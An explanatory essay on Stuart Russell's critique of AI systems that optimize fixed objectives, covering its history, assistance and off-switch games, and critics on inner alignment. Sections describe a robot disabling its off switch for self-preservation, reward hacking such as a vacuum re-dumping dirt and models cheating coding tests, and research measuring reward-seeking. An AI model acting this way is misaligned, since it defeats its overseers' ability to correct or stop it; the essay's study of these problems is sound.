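# Stuart Russell's "standard model" of AI: machines that optimize a fixed objective

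## The standard model and its history in control theory, operations research, statistics and economics

In artificial intelligence (AI), the standard model is the practice of building machines that optimize an objective people have fixed in advance. An objective is a quantity that the system maximizes or minimizes, such as the score in a board game or the length of a delivery route. Other fields use the same idea but call the objective a cost, loss, reward or utility. The term "standard model" comes from *Human Compatible* (2019), a book for general readers by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author, with Peter Norvig, of the best-selling AI textbook.

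Russell bases his definition of the standard model on a definition of intelligence, in which people are intelligent to the extent that we can expect their actions to achieve their objectives. AI researchers have applied the same test to machines from the start. But machines have no objectives of their own, so people supply them: "we build optimizing machines, we feed objectives into them, and off they go." The objective is therefore exogenous, meaning it comes from outside the problem and stays fixed while the machine solves it. Russell thinks this becomes more dangerous as machines become more capable, because people can rarely write down everything they want. The mathematician Norbert Wiener gave a similar warning in 1960. Russell's remedy is a machine that starts out unsure what people want and learns it from them.

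In the same passage, Russell extends the diagnosis beyond AI. Control engineers minimize a cost function, he writes, while operations researchers maximize a sum of rewards over time and statisticians minimize an expected loss. Economists design policies and mechanisms to maximize the utility of individuals, the welfare of groups or the profit of companies. If he is right, much of applied mathematics states problems in the same flawed way, and AI researchers cannot simply borrow a solution from these fields. The history confirms that the fields share this form, but it gives less support to two other ideas that readers may take from the passage: that AI inherited the model from these fields, and that nobody in them asked where objectives come from.

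### Quadratic cost in control theory

Control theorists design the devices that steer physical systems, from jumbo jets to insulin pumps. Until about 1960, they worked mostly on systems with one input and one output, and studied how such systems respond to signals of different frequencies (Bernhard and Deschamps, *Kalman on dynamics and control*, 2017). Some of them already worked on optimization, a problem that the engineer Rudolf Kalman traced to work by Wiener and Hall in about 1943. Kalman's 1960 paper gave the subject its present shape, and his solution was easier to turn into efficient algorithms than the early ones, especially for systems with several inputs.

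In Kalman's version the engineer describes the system by a list of numbers x, its state (for an aircraft, positions and speeds). The state changes linearly in response to a control u and produces a measurable output y. The engineer then looks for the control that minimizes

V = ‖x(t₁)‖²_A + ∫ ( ‖y(t)‖²_Q + ‖u(t)‖²_R ) dt.

The first term penalizes distance from the target at the final time t₁. The two terms inside the integral penalize deviation along the way and effort. The matrices A, Q and R set the weights of these penalties. Kalman proved that the best control is always a linear function of the current state, u = −Cx, and that an engineer can compute the gain C by solving a single differential equation backwards from t₁. Engineers on the Apollo lunar program used the theory almost immediately. The theorem holds for every admissible choice of A, Q and R, and it gives no basis for choosing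 among them.

A one-step autopilot makes the division of labor plain. Suppose an aircraft is x degrees off level, and a correction of u degrees leaves it at x + u. Let the cost be q(x+u)² + ru², where q weighs the remaining tilt and r weighs the effort and discomfort of correcting it. Setting the derivative 2q(x+u) + 2ru to zero gives the best correction:

u = −qx/(q+r).

With x = 4 and q = r = 1, the best correction is −2. The cost is then 8, against 16 for doing nothing and 16 for levelling the aircraft in one move. With r = 3, the best correction shrinks to −1. Each answer is optimal for its own cost. The engineer can't use the calculus to find out whether the aircraft should come back briskly or gently, because whoever chose q and r has already decided that. Only the ratio r/q matters, so the objective comes down to one number that a person picked.

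Russell's description fits optimal control better than it fits control theory as a whole, because minimizing a cost function is one tradition within the field. Bernhard and Deschamps also describe pole placement, in which the engineer chooses the gain directly so that errors die away at a desired rate, without writing down a cost. A person must still choose the specification in advance, so pole placement does little to address worries about exogenous goals. *Maximum Principles* (2026), a post from a graduate seminar on feedback and learning, remarks that teachers of machine learning treat control as though it were a special kind of optimization problem.

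### Rewards, losses and utilities

Operations research grew out of military planning in the Second World War. Its best-known tool is linear programming, for which George Dantzig devised a general solution method in 1947. The planner chooses nonnegative quantities x to minimize cᵀx subject to Ax ≥ b. In a diet problem, c lists the price of each food, A lists the nutrients in each, and b lists the amount of each nutrient a person needs. Reboot's *How We Became (Ir)rational*, a review of a recent history by the computer scientist Benjamin Recht, describes an early attempt to find the cheapest adequate diet for Americans. The answer cost less than $40 a year and consisted of flour, evaporated milk, cabbage, spinach and navy beans. The calculation was correct, but the problem didn't account for taste or variety.

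Many decisions come in sequence, and for these Richard Bellman developed dynamic programming in the 1950s. Its central equation defines the value V of being in a situation s:

V(s) = max over a of [ R(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′) ].

In words, the value of a situation is the immediate reward R for the best available action a, plus the average value of the situations s′ that may follow, discounted by a factor γ. The planner can work backwards from the end and never has to list every possible sequence of actions. It again takes R as given, and adding rewards together fixes the objective in a second way. A person's ranking of whole futures reduces to a sum of rewards only if it is stationary, meaning that if two futures begin with the same event and the person prefers one of them, they must still prefer it once that event has passed. Russell points out that a rational agent need not satisfy this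 condition, and that it rules out any change of preferences over time.

In statistics, Abraham Wald took the corresponding step between 1939 and 1950, when he recast estimation and testing as decisions with consequences. A rule δ turns data X into an estimate of an unknown quantity θ, a loss function L measures how bad each error is, and the statistician looks for a rule with low expected loss, E[L(θ, δ(X))]. The same data can give different answers under different loss functions. If three trains arrived 0, 0 and 9 minutes late, the best single number to predict the next delay is the mean, 3, when loss is the squared error, but the median, 0, when loss is the absolute error. Wald wrote in 1939 that the choice of loss was not a mathematical or statistical question, since it depends on the purpose of the investigation.

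Economists took their version from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who proved in 1944 that anyone whose preferences among gambles satisfy a few axioms acts as if maximizing expected utility. One of the axioms is transitivity, which requires someone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. Expected utility is the average utility of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities: EU(a) = Σ P(s|a) U(s). The utility function U is "given" in a different sense than an engineering objective, because it describes what a person already wants and isn't chosen by a designer. An economist designing a tax or a health system for a whole population does have to choose an objective, a social welfare function W(u₁, …, uₙ) that combines everyone's utilities into one figure. The simplest such function adds the utilities up, while another gives extra weight to the worst off. The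 economist can work out the best policy under either function, but choosing between them is a moral and political decision.

### Did AI inherit the model?

Thus in all four fields, as in AI, someone specifies a quantity and a procedure finds the action that maximizes or minimizes it. This similarity is weak evidence that AI inherited the model from those fields, and Russell gives a different history. In *If We Succeed* (2022), he begins with Aristotle, who held that people deliberate about means and take the end as settled. In 1662 the French theologian Antoine Arnauld added uncertainty, advising people to maximize the expected value of the outcome. Daniel Bernoulli replaced money with utility in 1738, and von Neumann and Morgenstern later supplied the axioms. When AI emerged in the 1940s and 1950s, its founders needed a notion of intelligence, and this idea of rationality eventually prevailed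 over the imitation of human thought. The essay treats control theory, operations research and statistics as parallel cases rather than ancestors.

The chronology supports that reading. Russell says AI forged links with probability, statistics and control theory during the "AI winter" that followed the failure of expert systems (programs built from hand-written rules). In 1990, during that lean period, a Berkeley AI course drew twenty-five students. Early researchers had mostly studied human intelligence instead, trying to uncover how it works so they could automate it, according to an essay published by Solar Protocol. Their planning programs assumed that each action has one certain result, as *A Brief History of Artificial Intelligence* notes, although mathematical models of planning under uncertainty already existed. In a textbook passage that a reader posted on Douban, Russell and Norvig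 ask why AI did not grow up inside control theory or operations research, which had similar aims. Part of the answer is that AI researchers set out to reproduce human faculties such as creativity and language, which those fields ignored.

AI did have some direct links to these fields. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI, announced in 1958 that thinking machines had arrived. They published the article in the journal *Operations Research* and called their methods the field's "next advance" in its title, so the two communities were at least reading each other's work. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward, descends directly from the neighboring fields. Russell traces the algorithmic study of such sequential decisions to economics and operations research, citing Bellman and the game theorist Lloyd Shapley. The older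 algorithms could handle problems with up to about a million states. Reinforcement learning applied the same formulation to backgammon, with 10¹⁹ positions, and Go, with 10¹⁷⁰. The reward function in such a program is Bellman's R, which AI did inherit. Such borrowing is now routine, and computer science students learn about Kalman's quadratic cost from course notes such as the University of Washington's *Linear Dynamics and LQG*, which uses a helicopter as the example.

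Recht's history, *The Irrational Decision* (2026), suggests a common origin for much of this. According to Bultheel's (2026) review for the Mathematical Association of America, Recht argues that digital computers entrenched a mathematical idea of rationality because they could solve optimization problems and games, support large randomized trials and make statistical predictions. Wiener, von Neumann and the information theorist Claude Shannon, who all appear in the early chapters, each belong to the history of several of these fields. On this account, AI seems to have developed alongside its neighboring fields more than out of them.

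Early AI planning programs already worked towards goals that a programmer had typed in, years before the links of the late 1980s, so AI did not merely copy the fixed objective from control theory. This matters for Russell's argument because, if it had, researchers could hope to drop the objective along with the other borrowed ideas. Convenience is a likelier explanation for the pattern. A problem with a stated objective has a right answer, and people can prove theorems about it and compare programs on it. These advantages don't depend on where the idea came from, so they will still attract researchers who try to replace the model.

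### Earlier work on unknown and disputed objectives

Russell's *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* makes a harsher charge, that neither AI nor the neighboring disciplines "have much to say about how to identify the purposes we really desire." This goes too far about the neighboring disciplines, because control engineers were publishing their concerns about the problem within five years of Kalman's paper.

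*On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, a 1965 report for NASA by Obermayer and Muckler, calls the choice of cost arbitrary and subjective. Software could by then compute the best controller once an engineer supplied the cost matrices, so engineers tried different matrices until the result looked good. The report quotes two practitioners who admitted that when engineers work this way, "the real criterion of performance is judgment." Obermayer and Muckler also doubt that a single number can express what people want from even a fairly simple system, and suggest that it may be pointless to work hard to find the best controller for such a narrow target.

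Their alternative was to work backwards from a controller to the cost it minimizes. Kalman had asked in 1964 which costs, if any, a given controller minimizes, and this question became known as the inverse problem of optimal control. In the autopilot example, rearranging the formula for the best correction gives r/q = −(x+u)/u. An observer who sees the autopilot answer a tilt of 4 degrees with a correction of −2 can infer that r/q is 1, while a correction of −1 implies a ratio of 3. The observer cannot tell q = r = 1 from q = r = 10, since both produce the same behavior. A correction of −5, which overshoots, would require a negative ratio, so no sensible cost of this form makes it optimal. Kalman proved a similar but more general result: for linear systems with one control and a quadratic cost, a controller is optimal for some cost exactly when its feedback reduces the effect of variations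 in the components. The restriction to sensible costs is essential because otherwise, as Obermayer and Muckler observe, one can invent a loss function that makes any controller optimal, even an unstable one.

They then applied the method to people, using published mathematical models of human operators at manual control tasks to compute the cost functions that those operators would have been minimizing. The data were inconclusive. Some of the models did not fit the theory, though a few trends were consistent with people optimizing something. They also describe a more informative earlier study, in which Leonard compared models of human operators with the settings that would minimize average squared error. The two were close except for aileron control in a simulated F-80 jet, where the subject had controlled the ailerons loosely and concentrated on pitch. An experimenter who assumed that all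 errors mattered equally would judge this to be poor flying, but the subject may have been flying well towards a different objective.

Inference of this kind spread beyond engineering. Park's *Choice of Performance Index for the Optimal Control of Macroeconomic Systems* used the inverse problem to select an objective for a government's economic policy. Inverse reinforcement learning, Russell's contribution from 1998 onwards, infers a reward function from observed behavior. Russell describes it as a sequential form of preference elicitation, related to methods that economists already had. The idea is as old as the concept of utility. Russell remarks that Bernoulli's utilities can't be observed directly and have to be inferred from a person's choices.

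Other scholars preferred to ask people about their objectives. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976) gives analysts a procedure for interviewing a decision-maker about trade-offs, such as how much extra noise would be worth a shorter trip to a new airport, and for combining the answers into a utility function. Simon, an economist as well as a founder of AI, had already questioned in the 1950s whether people have such a function to report. In Simon's account, people "satisfice". They set a level that would be good enough, take the first option that reaches it, and raise or lower the level as the search proves easy or hard. Russell Ackoff, a pioneer of operations research, criticized the field in "The Future of Operational Research Is Past" (1979). Ackoff argued that managers face sets of interacting problems whose aims are in dispute, and that the optimal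 solution to a model is seldom the optimal solution to the manager's problem. Recht similarly holds, according to Bultheel, that people cannot optimize a decision when they cannot settle on a single goal or cannot quantify it.

Economists had two further reasons to examine objectives closely. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule for combining individual rankings into a social ranking can satisfy all of a short list of modest conditions, so any social welfare function is open to dispute. Principal-agent theory, developed largely in the 1970s, studies what happens when an employee's goals differ from the employer's. A later result in that theory, by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom in 1991, is very close to Russell's concern. They showed that strong rewards for the part of a job that an employer can measure draw effort away from the part that the employer can't. The comparison with machines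 is imperfect because an employee has private interests, while a machine has only the objective its designers gave it.

Russell's considered position is narrower than the charge quoted earlier, and easier to defend. In *If We Succeed*, he calls uncertainty about objectives "a surprisingly understudied topic" and directs this criticism mainly at AI. In the 1980s, researchers accepted that a machine may be unsure of the state of the world and of the effects of its actions, but still assumed that it knows the objective perfectly. The neglect is defensible when a machine can never learn more about the objective, because it may as well average over the possibilities and treat the average as certain. Suppose the autopilot has q = 1 and x = 4, and r is equally likely to be 1 or 3. It can act as though r were 2, correct by −4/3, and incur an expected cost of about 10.67. This reasoning fails if the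 machine can learn more. If the autopilot could learn r from the pilot before acting, its expected cost would fall by about 0.67, to 10, which gives it a reason to ask that a machine with a fixed objective lacks.

Most of the earlier work separates learning an objective from optimizing it. Keeney and Raiffa's analyst finishes the interview before the optimization begins, and Kalman's inverse problem starts from a controller that already exists. Auctions are an exception. William Vickrey showed in 1961 that if the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, each bidder does best to bid what the item is worth to him or her. The auctioneer doesn't know at the start what people want, but learns it from their bids and gives the item to the person who values it most. Economists therefore had a working theory of procedures that gather preferences as they go, decades before AI researchers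 took up the question. However, each bidder in such an auction only has to report one number. Russell's example is the choice of a medical treatment, where patients, families, doctors and insurers all have a stake, and nobody has reduced their preferences to a price.

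## Russell's case against fixed objectives, and his alternative

Russell's argument against the standard model starts from the premise that people can rarely state their objectives completely and correctly. A machine with a fixed objective pursues the objective they stated, even if they meant something else. A capable enough machine can do this better by acquiring resources and preventing anyone from interfering. A wrong objective therefore does more harm as machines become more capable. Russell adds that the machine doesn't need to be conscious or have purposes of its own, since people supply the dangerous objectives.

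### Getting exactly what one asked for

King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and his food and his daughter turned to gold too. Russell calls this kind of mistake the King Midas problem, according to the summary of his book in *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, a 2020 interview by 80,000 Hours. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats an example from Russell's textbook, in which a robot vacuum cleaner earns a reward each time it cleans up dirt. The robot maximizes its reward by repeatedly dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again. Russell exempts puzzles and board games from his criticism, since their rules define what counts as winning.

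Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, gave similar examples. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner before the owner learns that production should have stopped six months earlier. If the rules for victory in a war game differ from what people want for their country, a machine trained on the game might win on points and sacrifice the country. Wiener concluded that people who cannot interrupt a machine "had better be quite sure that the purpose put into the machine" is the one they desire, and "not merely a colorful imitation of it."

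Russell shortens this passage when he quotes it, leaving out Wiener's reason why people cannot interrupt the machine. Wiener's machine acts so fast and so irrevocably that its operators lack the information to step in before it has finished. It doesn't resist them, so a slower machine or a better alarm would address much of Wiener's concern. Russell's argument also needs the premise that a machine can better achieve its objective by preventing interference.

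Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, argued in 2008 that self-preservation is a useful subgoal for a machine with almost any goal. Russell's version is that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for delivering coffee and 0 otherwise, and there is a 10% chance that someone will switch it off on the way. Its expected reward is 0.9 if it leaves the switch alone and 1 if it disables the switch. The robot therefore does better by protecting itself, even though no programmer gave it a survival instinct. Acquiring money and computing power is also a useful subgoal, because they help with most objectives.

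Capability matters here because the robot must be able to disable the switch and must predict that doing so will help it achieve its objective. If a machine can do neither, a bad objective is a nuisance that someone can correct. The machine also cannot be expected to notice the mistake. Russell told 80,000 Hours that many agents trained by reinforcement learning contain no representation of their objective. The training process supplies the reward, so the finished agent has no way to assess whether that reward was the right one.

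### Feeds that maximize clicks

Russell's example of a system already in use is the software that selects posts on social media, which typically maximizes click-through, the probability that a user clicks on what appears. He argues that the software gets more clicks by changing users' preferences to make the users more predictable than by finding out what they like and showing them more of it, and that people with extreme political views are more predictable. He says the consequences include the resurgence of fascism and potentially the end of NATO.

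An algorithm could get more clicks by changing a user's tastes. Suppose a user clicks on 50% of moderate posts and 30% of extreme ones, but after seeing ten extreme posts acquires a taste for them and clicks on 80% of those that follow. Over 100 posts, a moderate feed gets 50 clicks on average. An extreme feed gets 3 from the first ten posts and 72 from the other ninety, or 75 in all. An algorithm that maximizes only the next click will show a moderate post every time, so the user's tastes will never change. Russell's story therefore requires an algorithm that also counts later clicks.

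Twitter's ranking algorithm in April 2023 doesn't obviously fit Russell's argument. It predicted ten kinds of engagement with each tweet, such as a reply or a two-minute pause, according to *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023). But platforms also compare versions of their algorithms to find the ones that keep users coming back, and engineers who do this could unintentionally select for long-term effects on users.

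The example contains two claims, that feeds serve the wrong objective and that they alter people's preferences, and these need different evidence.

The evidence for the claim about the wrong objective is fairly good. In February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users and collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each of them and the ten latest tweets from accounts they followed. Participants rated both sets, mixed in random order. The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the ratings vary), and more hostility to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. Participants wanted the algorithm's tweets slightly more overall, by 0.06, but its political tweets less, by 0.18. Yet Twitter's own tests had found that people spend more time on the site with the algorithm than without it. At least for political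 content, what held people's attention differed from what they said they wanted. The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole, and the Berkeley center that Russell founded paid for the study.

Research on 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) offers similar evidence. *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values* (Petrova, 2026) reports that the feed favors posts at odds with users' stated values. The researchers suggest that this happens because people reply to posts they dislike. Replies make such posts more visible, and the effect is stronger for Democrats, according to 24matins' *X pousse les contenus qui provoquent la colère* (2026). An algorithm that counts an angry reply as a success has a badly chosen objective.

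Asking people what they want does not fully solve the problem. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the tweets by participants' own ratings, anger and hostility fell, but mostly because tweets from the other political side disappeared. Users also disagree about which kind of feed they want. YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* reports a 2026 American poll in which 46% preferred chronological feeds and 26% algorithmic ones, but the heaviest users preferred the algorithm by 44% to 38%. The algorithm may suit heavy users, or it may have shaped their tastes, and the poll can't show which.

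Testing the claim that feeds alter preferences requires experiments that follow people over time, and their results are mixed. Researchers working with Meta turned off Facebook's algorithm for some users during the 2020 US election and found no measurable effect on their political attitudes, as Bocconi University notes. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, found an effect by also testing what happens when the algorithm is turned on. For seven weeks in 2023 they randomly assigned active American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed, which turned the algorithm on for some people who had been without it and off for some who had been using it.

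Gauthier and colleagues found that switching on X's algorithmic feed made users 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching it off had little effect, according to Nature Asia, because the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was gone. Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism* reports a sample of 4,965 users and notes that the earlier experiments could not show whether the algorithm had already shaped people's views before it was switched off.

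This is good evidence that a feed can change opinions, but it supports only part of Russell's account. The shift went in one political direction, whereas Russell predicts that people will move toward whichever extreme is nearer to them. Partisanship did not detectably change. Showing users activists whom they then choose to follow is enough to explain the shift, so the explanation does not require an algorithm that gains from making people predictable. An earlier test by Twitter and academic researchers compared the algorithmic feed with a chronological feed given to about two million users. It found that the algorithm favored right-leaning politicians and news sources, but *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) reports that it found no evidence that the algorithm amplified extreme groups.

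All of these experiments may understate the effect of ranking. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that people who post also learn from ranking which messages will spread, which gradually changes what is available to everyone. If so, even users with a chronological feed see posts written to rank well, and comparing them with users of the ranked feed misses that part of the effect. This is a reason to doubt the null results, but it isn't evidence for Russell's mechanism.

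### Three principles

*Human Compatible* proposes to replace the standard model with three principles:

1. The machine's only objective is to realize human preferences as fully as possible.
2. The machine is initially uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Human behavior is the ultimate source of information about them.

Russell uses "preferences" to mean a person's ranking of whole possible futures, including gambles among them, so the ranking covers much more than the task at hand. He told 80,000 Hours, for example, that a properly designed machine would sometimes refuse to tie a person's shoelaces, because people don't want to become helpless. The principle also makes a separate rule of self-preservation unnecessary, because the machine has reason to stay in working order only as far as this helps people. Russell uses "behavior" just as broadly, including commands, requests, choices,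 inaction, artifacts and social structures.

The machine still has a fixed objective in one sense, to satisfy human preferences, but the designer no longer specifies what those preferences are. Russell treats the standard model as an extreme special case of the new one, suitable when people can specify everything important that the machine can affect.

### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, with Russell among them, turned these ideas into a mathematical model. They called it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, and Russell now calls it an assistance game. A human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same payoff, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where s is the state of the world and a_H and a_R are their actions. The parameter θ describes what the human wants. The human knows θ but the robot doesn't. It starts with a prior, which gives the probability of each possible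 θ before the robot has observed anything, and the human knows this prior too. After each human action the robot updates its belief by Bayes' rule:

P(θ | a_H) ∝ P(a_H | θ) P(θ).

The robot raises the probability of the preferences that would have made the human's action likely. What it learns depends on the assumption in P(a_H | θ) about how people turn their preferences into actions.

In one example, a human and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple 1 − θ, and the robot's prior treats every θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The human makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Acting on the prior alone, the robot would make 50 of each, worth 50 in total, because 90 of one kind would be worth only 45 on average. Suppose the human makes two staples when θ is below 1/3, two paperclips when it is above 2/3, and one of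 each in between. A robot that sees two staples can infer that θ lies between 0 and 1/3, with an average of 1/6, so it makes 90 staples, worth 75 on average. Averaged over all three cases, the robot's output is worth about 66.7, a third more than without the observation.

The assistance game differs from inverse reinforcement learning partly in how the robot uses the reward it infers. If a robot inferred from a person's morning routine that coffee is rewarding and then adopted that reward as its own, it would try to get coffee for itself. In an assistance game, the robot's payoff is the person's payoff, so it brings the person coffee instead.

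The other difference is that the human knows the robot is learning. Inverse reinforcement learning normally assumes that people act as they would if they were alone. Take a person with θ = 0.49, who very slightly prefers staples. Alone, this person would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1. But a robot that assumed the person was acting as if alone would respond to this choice by making 90 staples, worth 45.9 to the person, when 50 of each would be worth 50. By making one of each, the person gives up 0.02 but gains 4.1 when the robot makes 50 of each. At the best solution, everyone with θ between 41/92 and 51/92 makes one of each, and the robot infers from that choice that θ is in this range.

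Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated human who guides a robot around a grid. Across 500 randomly chosen reward functions, demonstrations designed to teach gave the robot a better estimate of the reward than demonstrations that simply performed the task well. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a much faster way to solve such games, and teaching appeared again in the solutions to larger problems. These results describe ideal partners, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that real people can't be programmed to follow the optimal strategy, though they think it might help in training people to teach.

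The basic game also leaves out half of the problem with social media. It addresses the problem of machines pursuing the wrong objective, because a robot that learns what people want need not simply maximize clicks. But it doesn't allow the robot to change the human's preferences, θ, which stay fixed throughout. Russell acknowledges that real preferences change with experience, and that a machine might gradually mold them into ones that are easier to satisfy. He lists this among the new model's unsolved problems.

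### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues apply the same approach to the coffee robot problem. A robot is considering an action worth U to a human. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let the human decide whether to switch it off. Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and only the human knows which value it has.

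| Robot's choice | If U = +10 (probability 0.6) | If U = −10 (probability 0.4) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to the human | +10 | 0 | 6 |

Deferring is best because the human allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad. The robot's incentive to leave its switch working is the value of deferring minus the value of the next best choice, 6 − 2 = 4. An earlier proposal by Nate Soares and colleagues could at best make a robot indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

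The result depends on the human's decision carrying information about U. If the switch went off at random with probability 0.4, waiting would be worth only 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. The robot would then do better to disable the switch and get 2.

As with the autopilot, uncertainty about the objective changes the robot's behavior only if the robot can learn more. If it can't, it should act at once, just as it would if it were certain that the action is worth 2. If the human can respond, the robot should wait, which is worth 6. This is why Russell sees the flow of information about preferences while the machine is running as the main difference between the two models. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the office robot should likewise act on the average θ once the human has stopped providing evidence.

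The general result is an inequality:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

The left side is the value of deferring to a human who allows the action exactly when it is beneficial. The right side is the value of the better of the other two choices. The inequality always holds because max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0. Deferring is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The same idea appears in decision theory as the theorem that free information never has negative expected value.

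*Human Compatible* makes the stronger claim that machines that are uncertain about objectives "will necessarily defer to humans." The theorem supports this only if the robot's payoff is the human's payoff and the human knows the action's value and chooses accordingly, which real people don't always do. It also assumes that the game consists of a single decision, that waiting doesn't reduce the payoff, and that the human's response is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot with another source might disable the switch, learn what it needed to know, and then decide for itself.

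The assumption that waiting has no downside matters more as the robot learns. If it becomes 99% sure that the action is worth +10, acting at once is worth 9.8 and deferring 9.9, so the incentive to defer shrinks from 4 to 0.1. If a delay then reduced the value to the human by 0.5, the robot would go ahead without asking. Designers might try to prevent this by keeping the robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants. In the paper's simulations, this strengthened the incentive to defer but made the robot less useful, and the loss grew when the robot had more actions to choose from.

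## Critics who dispute the diagnosis

Russell asks AI researchers to give up a convenient way of working, so they need good reason to believe that the standard model is at fault. Some critics doubt that anyone holds it. Others accept that powerful AI could be dangerous but think Russell misidentifies the source of the danger, either because neural networks don't simply pursue the objectives used to train them or because chatbots can now work out what people mean.

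### A doctrine or a habit

A reviewer of *Human Compatible* on the Bayesian Investor blog questioned in January 2020 how standard the model is. The reviewer saw no consensus of experts promoting it, only people who found it a simple way to talk about goals in the abstract, few of whom defended it against Russell. The reviewer also doubted Russell's claim that AI researchers' neglect of uncertain objectives was "a huge blind spot". The reviewer argued that such uncertainty would have made the AI of the time more complex without a clear benefit, so most researchers were right to postpone the subject.

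The model can be standard in practice even if no researcher believes in it. Nearly all algorithms for search, logic, constraint satisfaction and reinforcement learning need a specified goal before they can start; a route planner, for example, needs a destination. Researchers never had to decide that people can write down everything they want, because they worked on problems where someone had already written down enough. The main exception is research on human-robot interaction, where the difficulty of stating objectives is hard to avoid.

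The reviewer's argument about the blind spot is stronger. As with the autopilot, uncertainty matters only if a machine can learn more before it acts, and few products in 2020 could. Social media feeds were an exception, since they collected new evidence about their users all day.

Some researchers defend reward maximization as a theory. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, proposed that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a single numerical reward. "Reward Is Enough" (2021), by David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton, goes further, suggesting that maximizing reward is enough to produce intelligence. To avoid hunger, a squirrel must recognize nuts, remember where it buried them and deal with rival squirrels, so maximizing even a simple reward can require many abilities.

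Both ideas have drawn replies. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) identifies the exact conditions a person's goals must meet for Sutton's claim to hold. These include von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms and a further condition on how rewards at different times add up, so the claim holds only for some goals. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) objects that intelligent agents must balance conflicting objectives, and proposes a separate reward for each. *Reward is not enough* (2022) rejects reward maximization more broadly, both as an account of intelligence and as a way to build safe machines.

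Silver and his co-authors don't really contradict Russell, because their hypothesis is about how to make machines capable and leaves open whether people would endorse the reward. If anything, it adds to Russell's worry, because if a reward as simple as food can produce a wide range of abilities, developers could build a very capable machine without settling what they want from it. Separate rewards help a little, since people can look at the trade-offs before choosing among them, but each reward is still fixed in advance.

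### What a network learns from its objective

A more serious objection concerns the phrase "we feed objectives into them." In modern AI, developers apply the objective during training, when an algorithm uses it to adjust the millions or billions of numbers inside a neural network. The finished network may pursue a different goal.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a well-known example in which researchers rewarded a game-playing agent for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right. "Get the coin" and "run right" earned the same reward on every training level, so the difference appeared only when someone moved the coin. In this case, the agent learned the wrong goal even though the objective was correct.

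Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced the terms "inner alignment" and "outer alignment" in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They imagined a network that itself searches for actions that score well on some internal criterion, and asked why this criterion should match the training objective. They called that question inner alignment. Outer alignment is whether the training objective matches what people want, which is the problem the King Midas story illustrates.

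Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher who blogs as TurnTrout, argued in his 2022 essay "Reward is not the optimization target" that reward is a tool for changing a network. When an action earns a high reward, the algorithm strengthens the computations that led to it, but the network need not pursue the reward or even represent it. Turner had spent two summers at Russell's center and had reviewed *Human Compatible* warmly. A note at the top of that review now says that its treatment of reward functions as "specifying goals" was a misconception. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* similarly argues that training favors any motivation that leads to the behavior it selects, so the coin-seeker and the right-runner would both survive.

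The argument does not cover every kind of AI. A program that plans with Bellman's equation compares actions by their predicted reward, so Russell's description of it is literally true. The writer Gwern has argued that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms, according to *when is reward ever the optimization target*. For networks that learn habits of action directly from reward, Turner cites an Anthropic experiment in which a model could rewrite its own reward function but did so in only 8 of about 33,000 trials. Models do often cheat on coding tasks, for example by typing in the answers a test expects. Turner regards this as finding an unintended solution rather than valuing the reward for its own sake.

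Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research, found a way to measure how far a model follows its grader's rewards rather than its developer's preferences. They trained two copies of a model on invented articles and textbooks. In the first copy's texts, the software that grades the model's code rewards one style of writing a loop, and the developer prefers another. The second copy's texts swap the two styles. The researchers then counted how often each copy used the first style. If the first copy used it 90% of the time and the second 20%, the measure would be the gap of 70 points.

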